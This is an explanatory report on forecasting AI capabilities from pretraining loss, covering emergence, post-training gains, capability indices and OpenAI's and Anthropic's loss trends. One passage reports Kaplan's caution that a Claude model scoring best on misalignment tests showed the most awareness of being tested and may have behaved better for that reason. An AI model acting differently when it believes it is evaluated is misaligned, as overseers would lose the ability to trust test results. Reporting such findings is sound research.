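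Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden gains without deciding beforehand which skills to test. They first tracked the loss on each example separately and grouped the examples that improved at the same time. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the examples by the position of the digit being predicted. They then split each example's loss by the direction in which training had moved the model's weights. This revealed a group of examples that needed a carried digit, which the plain loss curves had not shown. Because the method needs checkpoints from throughout training, it can explain past gains but can't predict them in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

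### Chance differences between training runs

A jump between two model sizes can also be partly luck. Large training runs are so expensive that researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

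At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers scored each answer by the surprisal of its least likely token, a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring didn't cause it.

This can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that models of four increasing sizes have a 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent chance of learning a skill, and that a model scores 80 if it learns the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over many training runs, the scores rise steadily: 8, 24, 48 and 72. But a developer who trains only one model of each size might get 0, 0, 80 and 80, and announce that the ability appears suddenly at the third size. A competitor using the same recipe with a different random seed could see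 the jump at the second or fourth size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, some copies scored near zero and the others scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around that level or better.

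The copies' loss on MMLU was also split, but their training loss formed a single smooth peak. Average loss therefore gave little sign of which copies had the ability, which seriously limits a forecast based on compression. The experiment differs somewhat from ordinary pretraining, though, because resetting part of a trained model only imitates a fresh run. The failing copies also failed because they could not answer in the required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same 10 percent of questions, all copies scored around the guessing level or better, so the role of chance may shrink as models grow.

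Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, instead studied complete training runs of ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some of the smaller ones never did. The training step at which a model learned the task varied from run to run, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

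The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, the researchers copied attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens that a model draws on at each position, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying the patterns of a few attention heads recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. The probability curve alone is weaker evidence, because a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred saves 13 bits but still looks flat on a plot of probability.

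If a new ability depends on an internal pattern, watching for the pattern may give earlier warning than watching the loss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this with copying, which relies on attention heads that look at the previous token. In four of five sets of Pythia checkpoints, an alarm based on those heads went off before the best possible alarm based on loss. In OLMo-1, an open model, the heads had formed by 8 billion training tokens, and copying passed the researchers' threshold at 12 billion. In its successor, OLMo-2, the heads had formed by 1 billion tokens, and copying passed the threshold at 21 billion. The method works because researchers already know how models copy text, but nobody has a comparable description of what a model needs to plan a cyberattack.

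### Checking a reported jump

A forecaster can check a reported jump by using a different scoring method, adding intermediate models, repeating the training runs and plotting the results against loss. Word in Context, the test that PaLM was the first to pass, is a good case for these checks because there is little published evidence for the jump.

Changing the score is the easiest check because it can reuse answers that the models have already given. On a task with several steps, the forecaster can count the correct steps. On a multiple-choice test, the probability a model assigns to the right answer is more useful than whether it chose that answer, provided the forecaster compares that probability with chance. When success is rare but possible, more attempts help. Patel and colleagues describe a method called PassUntil, which can measure very small chances of solving a problem and so reveal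 progress in small models. For Word in Context, which has two possible answers, the forecaster would check the average probability that GPT-3 and Chinchilla assigned to the right answer. If it rose with model size while accuracy stayed at 50 percent, PaLM's success was foreseeable.

Results on the same questions can also change when researchers sort the questions by difficulty or change the prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a claimed jump against both. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The date of such a jump depends on when someone tried the prompt.

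Testing intermediate models shows whether the rise is steep or only looks steep because too few models were tested. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and the 540-billion one about eight times as many, with no model in between. A gradual improvement over that range would look the same as a sudden one. Checkpoints saved during a single run can fill this kind of gap with little extra computation, as they did for Du and colleagues.

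Repeating training runs isn't feasible for a model the size of PaLM, but it is for smaller models, where an early success would be most informative. Even ten runs may be too few. If each run has a one in ten chance of learning a skill, all ten will fail about 35 percent of the time. A few successes among small models suggest that models of that size can already learn the skill and that larger ones will learn it more reliably.

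Plotting scores against loss separates the effect of size from the effect of better training. If small models trained for a long time and large models trained briefly start to improve at the same loss, the developer can use that loss as a threshold for the next model trained on the same data. The models in the Word in Context comparison came from three projects with different training data, so someone would have to measure all their losses again on the same text before making this plot. If the rise is still sharp with a continuous score, closely spaced models and repeated runs, the weaker models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. The forecaster can then give only a range of losses in which the ability might appear, and the range should be wide.

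## Correcting for gains made after pretraining

Pretraining loss measures a base model, but people mostly use models that have also gone through post-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, and that developers have since relied more on applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. Scores can now rise a long way without any change in the base model's loss, so a forecast based on that loss needs a correction for the later gains.

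### How scores rise while the loss stays fixed

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, often ones a computer can check, such as math problems or programs that must pass tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that solved a certain problem in 5 percent of its attempts might solve it in 60 percent afterwards, though the base model's loss is unchanged.

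Chain of thought helps because the model can work out intermediate results and use them in later steps. Suppose a model gets 47 × 68 right 5 percent of the time when it must answer immediately. If it first writes 47 × 60 = 2,820, then 47 × 8 = 376, and then adds the two, it needs only three easy steps. With 98 percent accuracy on each, it reaches the correct answer, 3,196, in 94 percent of attempts. The model's weights, and therefore its loss, are the same in both cases.

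A model can also use more computation by making several attempts. If it solves a programming problem in 20 percent of independent attempts and can run tests to see which one works, ten attempts give it an 89 percent chance of success. Tools also help, since a calculator does exact arithmetic and a search engine supplies facts the model never learned. According to Raschka, the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, is what lets the model apply its knowledge.

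In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for the combined effect of these changes in four measures of ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well the curves predicted later results. On three measures, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and another to other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

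The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, a forecaster should probably make a larger correction for competition mathematics than for work that a computer can't mark. The data don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and computation per answer, because developers increased both at about the same time.

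### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One of the four measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Averaging the benchmark scores would not work well, because researchers rarely test every model on every benchmark, and a benchmark that separates weak models is usually too easy for strong ones. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Epoch AI gives the basic formula for a related index of mathematical ability, where it applies to individual questions:

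expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The same idea works for whole benchmarks. In this made-up example, a is 1 for both benchmarks and b is 0 for the easy one.

| Model | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
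|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model Y's score on the easy benchmark gives it an ability of 2. Its 27 percent on the hard benchmark then puts that benchmark's difficulty at 3, so Z's 73 percent there implies an ability of 4. X and Z have no benchmark in common, but Y's results on both benchmarks put them on the same scale. A real calculation uses many more models and benchmarks and fits all the values at once.

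The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures a finished model at particular settings, such as a limit on how long it may reason, so it includes gains made after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organization, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so an AECI score isn't directly comparable with an ECI score.

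A single index also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On separate indices, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Even a perfect forecast of the overall score would not have shown which model was better at software engineering.

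### Models with equal loss and different scores

Kaplan used the AECI to show how much ability can change while loss stays almost the same. The losses and AECI scores below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's charts by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores as a check. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

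| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
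| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. The three Claude models have equal losses, as one would expect if their base models are the same or very similar, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap in scores to reinforcement learning.

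Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which could distort comparisons between the companies. This matters less for comparisons within one company, and the public scores show nearly the same pattern. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Claude 3.6 Sonnet is 129.0 to 139.1, so its small gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain is much clearer, since its range starts at 138.1. Some of that gain comes from longer computation, because Epoch AI let the model use up to 64,000 reasoning tokens.

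GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI. Epoch AI's ranges for the two models don't overlap, so the order is probably right. GPT-4.5's lower loss may still have raised its score. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because, like GPT-4.5, it is not a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, although some of the gain may come from better post-training in the nine months between them. The change from GPT-4o to o3 raised the score by more than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 did.

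The gap can be larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Over that time, the public ECI rose from 125.8 to 152.0, while a forecast from loss alone would have predicted very little improvement. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 10 points, and the tokenizer change may hide some progress in pretraining, but neither problem seems large enough to reverse his conclusion.

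### Ivanov's estimate of progress at fixed loss

These comparisons show that a correction is necessary but give no general figure for it. Ivanov estimated one in November 2026 from 19 open-weight reasoning models, after measuring their losses on recent text. The models have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The sample includes every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine Ivanov used.

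The regression predicts a finished model's ECI from its base model's loss and its own release date:

ECI = constant − s × loss + r × release date

Ivanov corrected the loss for differences between tokenizers. The slope s gives the gain from better prediction, and r gives the gain per year when the loss stays the same. The equation fits the scores with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov estimated r at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

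For comparison, Ivanov used a method from Epoch AI to calculate how fast the best open reasoning models were improving overall. They gained 13.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval from 11.6 to 14.9. Models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of that rate, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent.

Simple changes to the method hardly affected the 52 percent figure. More drastic changes, such as using models from only one developer, sometimes affected it more, but the margin of error included 52 percent each time.

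### Using the estimate in a forecast

The regression is simplest to use when a developer plans to keep its base model and improve only the post-training. If the next version comes out eight months later, the predicted gain is 6.9 × 8/12, or 4.6 points, with a range of 3.2 to 6.0 points from the ends of the interval for r.

When the base model changes too, the forecaster adds the two gains:

expected gain = s × fall in loss + 6.9 × years

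Ivanov's article doesn't give a value for s, but a forecaster can estimate one from a developer's past models. Suppose a developer's loss has fallen by 0.03 bits per byte a year while its ECI has risen by 13.3 points a year. If 6.9 of those points would have come without any fall in loss, the other 6.4 came from the fall, so each reduction of 0.01 bits per byte adds about 2.1 points. A forecaster who ignored the release date would attribute all 13.3 points to the fall in loss and estimate that the same reduction adds about 4.4 points.

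| Fall in loss next year, in bits per byte | Expected gain from loss alone | Expected gain from loss and date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.06 | 26.6 | 19.7 |

The two methods agree as long as loss keeps falling at the old rate, so the simpler one can look reliable for years. When the rate changes, the simpler method predicts too little progress if pretraining stalls and too much if pretraining speeds up, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Setting r to the ends of its interval gives 17.6 and 21.8 points for the last forecast in the table.

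Those ranges reflect only the uncertainty about r. A single model can also score above or below the average for its loss and date. For example, if the scores of the 19 models have a standard deviation of 7 points, an R² of 0.90 leaves a typical error of about 2.2 points per model, which is nearly as large as four months of expected progress at fixed loss.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

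Nineteen models is a small sample for this purpose, and some are probably similar because they come from the same developer. The R² of 0.90 also measures how well the equation fits the models Ivanov used to build it. A harder test would be to fit the equation to the models from 2025 and forecast those from 2026.

We can roughly check r by comparing the public ECI scores of reasoning models that share a base model. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and an updated version in May. At 6.9 points a year, the update should have scored 2.4 points higher, and Epoch AI's scores rose by that amount, from 139.3 to 141.7. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-A22B in April 2025 and its "Thinking" version in July. The expected gain was 1.7 points, but the score rose by 5.9, from 139.3 to 145.3. Different test settings may explain part of that, and each score is uncertain by roughly 3 points. Ivanov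 may also have used some of these models in the regression, so the DeepSeek match isn't independent confirmation. The Qwen result suggests that a single good round of post-training can add several months' worth of average progress.

The 52 percent also compares two different groups, because the 6.9 points describe all 19 models and the 13.3 points describe only the leading ones. It is therefore not the share of progress that came from post-training. Dividing 6.9 by the faster trend of 16.6 points that Ivanov quotes from Epoch AI would give 42 percent.

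The date term has a similar problem, because it captures any improvement over time that the loss doesn't reflect. That includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also changes in pretraining data that raise ability at the same loss. Developers may also have trained later models on questions closer to the benchmarks, or on the output of stronger models.

Errors in the measured loss could also inflate the date term. If measured loss is only a rough indicator of a base model's quality, the regression will underestimate s. Because newer base models tend to be better, the date term would then include some of the improvement that came from pretraining. Ivanov uses several text mixtures, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but can't rule out qualities of the base model that average loss doesn't measure at all.

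Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the best closed models, and OpenAI's figures give some reason for doubt. Four months passed between o1 and o3, so the regression would predict a gain of 2.3 points at fixed loss. The actual gain was 6.5 points on the AECI and 4.5 on the public index. However, this is only one pair of models, from a period when reasoning methods were new and improving quickly.

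The regression also leaves out the initial jump from ordinary to reasoning models, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models have improved 6 points a year. Another new method could cause a similar break in the trend, and a correction that assumes a steady yearly gain would miss it.

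### Whether better base models gain more from later training

Some researchers think that a correction like Ivanov's gives post-training too much credit. Pachocki argues that the methods for improving models are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki believes GPT-4's base model was good enough to reason effectively with a chain of thought, and that this made the o-series of reasoning models possible. But Pachocki's article also names advances outside pretraining as one of four difficulties with using perplexity, as noted in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

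Later training is likely to depend on the base model, because reinforcement learning of the kind described above needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a developer lets a model try each problem 64 times. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once on 0.6 percent of the problems, while a model with a 1 in 100 chance will do so on 47 percent, giving the training far more successes to reinforce.

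Raising a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 saves 6.6 bits. If the problem has a single correct solution of 500 tokens, that is only 0.013 bits per token on that solution. Real problems usually have many valid solutions, so the exact figure would differ, but a modest fall in loss could still turn a task that reinforcement learning can't improve into one that it can.

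Anthropic has some evidence that stronger base models learn more from post-training, although it concerns behavior rather than ability. 机器之心 describes Kaplan's comparison of four Claude models post-trained in the same batch. Scores on automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

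The equal-loss comparisons don't refute Pachocki's claim. If o3's base model was about as good as GPT-4o's, both could have had the same potential, and OpenAI may have learned to use more of it. But the claim is hard to test if researchers discover a base model's potential only after post-training has brought it out. Someone who knew GPT-4o's loss in May 2024 could not have predicted whether a finished model with that loss would score 127 or 149.

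Compression may be a better guide when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the finished models can do in this setting.

If Pachocki is right, the forecasting equation needs another term, because Ivanov's version adds the same number of points per year to every base model. Suppose a round of reinforcement learning adds 10 points to a model with a loss of 0.60 bits per byte and 15 points to one with a loss of 0.55. A forecaster who assumed a gain of 10 for both would underestimate the better model's score by 5 points. A term that multiplies the loss by the release date would let the yearly gain vary with the loss, but 19 models are probably too few to estimate its coefficient well.

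A developer could measure how the gain from post-training varies with a base model's loss by giving the same post-training to several base models with similar training data. The developer could then fit a line to the results and use it to forecast the gain for the next base model. Until someone publishes such results, forecasts from the additive equation will be least certain for base models with a much lower loss than any in the sample.

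## Extrapolating a loss trend and saying what will come with it

The forecasts so far start from a measured loss or one derived from a planned training run. Forecasting what a company will have next year also requires a guess at how fast its loss will fall. The best public data for this is the loss curve that Pachocki published in November 2026, with remarks on what OpenAI's models could do at various points along it. A reader can use the curve to forecast when the loss will reach a certain level and, with much more difficulty, which abilities will come with it.

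### OpenAI's loss data

OpenAI measured the base models of 13 systems, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary of the article. The other figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
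| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Perplexity on code fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.1 means that the average uncertainty about the next token is the same as in an even choice among 2.1 options. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematical results.

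Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. With t in years from the break, the fit is

loss = loss at the break − 0.022 × t, before the break

loss = loss at the break − 0.156 × t, after it

The loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as before, based on a fit that excludes the internal model. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

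The slower rate averages very uneven progress. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only another 0.008 over the two years to o3. A forecaster who started the first line at GPT-4 and ended it at o3 would get an old rate of 0.004 a year instead of 0.022, and the acceleration would look much larger.

### From a loss to a date

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Take the middle of that window, 0.69, and start from 0.76, roughly the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra:

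time = fall in loss ÷ yearly rate = 0.07 ÷ 0.156 = 0.45 years

The fall in loss would take 5.4 months, ending in late April 2027. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would take 3.2 years, until January 2030. The table also includes other rates and a second starting point, the internal model's loss.

| Yearly fall in loss | Where the rate comes from | Months from 0.76 to 0.69 | Months from 0.732 to 0.69 |
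|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | METR's line before the break | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| 0.041 | Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 20.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.088 | Four times the old rate | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.156 | METR's line after the break | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.220 | Ten times the old rate | 3.8 | 2.3 |

The choice of starting point matters because OpenAI's chart plots released models at their release dates but the internal model at its evaluation date. At the new rate, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model is about two months of progress. A forecast should therefore specify whether it predicts when a model will first reach 0.69 inside the company or when customers will first be able to use one that does. The internal date is earlier and may matter more for safety.

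Loss cannot keep falling in a straight line for long. At 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in under five years, which is impossible because code is full of names and comments that no predictor could guess. Even over the next five months, the share of avoidable loss removed depends on the floor, the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.30 and 44 percent if it is 0.60.

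Companies can also change their schedules. 机器之心 reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A similar delay at OpenAI would lengthen the 5.4-month forecast by about 25%. However, Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which could make even the new rate too slow.

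### Whether the acceleration is real

Two lines fit the data better than one, but this is weak evidence of a break. A commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion of another METR trend, points out that two lines always fit better, since the extra freedom can't make the fit worse. METR's fit has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, a height and the date of the break), estimated from at most 13 models.

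A cruder comparison doesn't require choosing a break in the trend. Loss fell by 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about four times as fast. This comparison doesn't show when the acceleration began, but it suggests that the acceleration isn't an artifact of METR's fit.

Mowshowitz relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurements, and considers this possible but doubtful. How much each suspected flaw could explain depends on when it would have affected the data.

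OpenAI is known to have changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, almost two years before the break. Suppose that the newer tokens are 3 percent longer on this code and that OpenAI didn't correct for it. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal 0.878 in GPT-4's tokens. Some of the apparent plateau would really have been progress, so the estimated rate before the break would be too low and the acceleration exaggerated. But this can't account for the fall in loss in 2026. For the tokenizer alone to explain the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have had to make its tokens 16 percent shorter, and newer tokenizers usually make them longer.

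Ord's other objection, that recent models train on more code, is harder to dismiss. A steady increase in the share of code would lower the loss without a break in the trend, but a sudden increase around the start of 2026 could cause one, and outsiders can't rule that out. Ivanov found that the choice of text mattered little for open-weight models, which makes it less likely that code explains most of the fall, though this may not hold for OpenAI's closed models.

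The small test set is a weaker reason to doubt that there is a trend, because every model is tested on the same documents. A few projects or coding styles could still dominate the sample and exaggerate the fall. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Why loss might have fallen faster

Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. gw (2026) offers an explanation based on public information in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In a few successive scale-ups, the company could then apply that research and the computing power it had been unable to use. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months,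 which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the steep part of the curve is partly a company catching up with where it would otherwise have been. The long-run average of 0.041 a year might then be a better guide than either of METR's rates, and loss would reach 0.69 in mid-2028 rather than spring 2027. If better research methods are driving the fall, and especially if AI is speeding up that research, the steep rate could continue or increase.

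A plot of loss against training compute would help separate these explanations, and Raschka would like to see one. If the 2026 models lie on the older models' curve, OpenAI mainly used more computing power, whereas if they lie below it, the methods improved. Methods seem to have mattered a great deal at Anthropic. 机器之心 quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less.

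A break in one company's trend also needn't mean that the whole industry has sped up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, makes this point about ability scores. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company led the field after its speed-up, so a chart of the best scores can suggest that the industry accelerated twice, even though each company did so only once.

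### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses offer a partial check on OpenAI's, since a flaw specific to OpenAI's code would not affect Anthropic's results. Both companies released a model in March 2023 and another in February 2025, and both had an unreleased model in November 2026, so their losses can be compared over the same periods.

| | March 2023 | February 2025 | November 2026 | Yearly fall, first period | Yearly fall, second period |
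|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.876 (GPT-4.5) | 0.732 (internal model) | 0.017 | about 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.313 (Claude 1) | 0.279 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.225 (internal model) | 0.017 | about 0.03 |

OpenAI's rate rose nearly fivefold, while Anthropic's nearly doubled. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This would fit gw's account, in which only OpenAI had a backlog to clear.

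Loss fell faster across Anthropic's three unreleased models, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November, a rate of 0.052 a year. Three models over three months are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on released models alone. The August model had almost the same loss as Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237), which came out later.

The two companies' levels can't be compared directly, because the companies used different texts and tokenizers. Anthropic's 0.225 doesn't mean that its models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. Even equal yearly falls, like those in the first period, don't show equal progress, because the two texts have different floors.

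For the same reason, Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 has no known equivalent on Anthropic's scale. A forecaster could try to convert it by pairing models with similar ability scores, but that would assume equal loss means equal ability, which the forecast is supposed to test.

### The missing break in ability scores

OpenAI's models began improving faster at compression in early 2026, but METR finds no matching acceleration in their scores on the ECI or the METR Capability Index. The scores should have accelerated if faster gains in compression meant faster growth in ability. METR had some reason to expect this, because it considers loss likely to be related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

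In a December 5 research note summarized by Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores combine progress in this skill with progress in the base model.

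Suppose a company gains 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, 2 points come from better prediction and 12 from better use of output tokens. In the second, 10 come from prediction and 4 from output tokens. The gain from prediction is five times larger in the second year, but the total gain is the same.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It should be testable. If it is right, a break should appear in early 2026 on tasks where models must answer immediately, because they can't use extra tokens. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI found more tasks becoming possible without a written chain of thought as loss fell. That is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't establish a break in early 2026.

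Until someone runs this test, a forecaster shouldn't assume that ability will improve seven times as fast because loss is falling seven times as fast. Loss may reach 0.69 soon, but overall ability may by then have improved no more than it usually does in five months.

### Forecasting an overall score

Kaplan writes that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this on finished models, using their AECI scores. A straight line fitted to four released models (Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) rises 6.5 AECI points for each 0.01 fall in loss. The table compares the line's predictions with the scores of the three internal models, which were not used in the fit.

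| Internal model | Loss | Score predicted from loss | Actual AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 179.6 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184.2 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188.1 | 186.3 |

The predictions are too high by 2 to 4 points, which is good for a line fitted to four models. But extrapolating from release dates works at least as well. Between June and September 2026, the scores of released models rose from 169.9 (Fable 5) to 177.4 (Opus 5.5), or 2.5 points a month. Extending that pace, and counting the internal models as one month ahead of releases, predicts each of their scores to within 2 points. The one-month lead was chosen after seeing the data, so this doesn't show that dates predict scores better than loss does. It does show how hard it is to demonstrate that loss adds anything to a forecast based on dates when loss is falling steadily over time.

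### Dating a loss and naming an ability

An overall score doesn't show what a model can do that its predecessors couldn't. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. The forecast therefore gives a range on the curve and, with METR's rates, a range of dates, but it doesn't name any ability that anyone could test for in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted where on the vertical axis each capability would fall. Pachocki's examples don't answer this objection, because OpenAI published the losses and the abilities together, after its models had already shown those abilities.

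Pachocki's list shows, for example, that a base model with a loss of about 0.76 could produce new mathematics when given OpenAI's post-training and enough computation per answer. It doesn't show that a loss of 0.76 was necessary, because a model at 0.80 with better post-training might have done the same. Even a model at 0.74 might have failed if its post-training had been worse.

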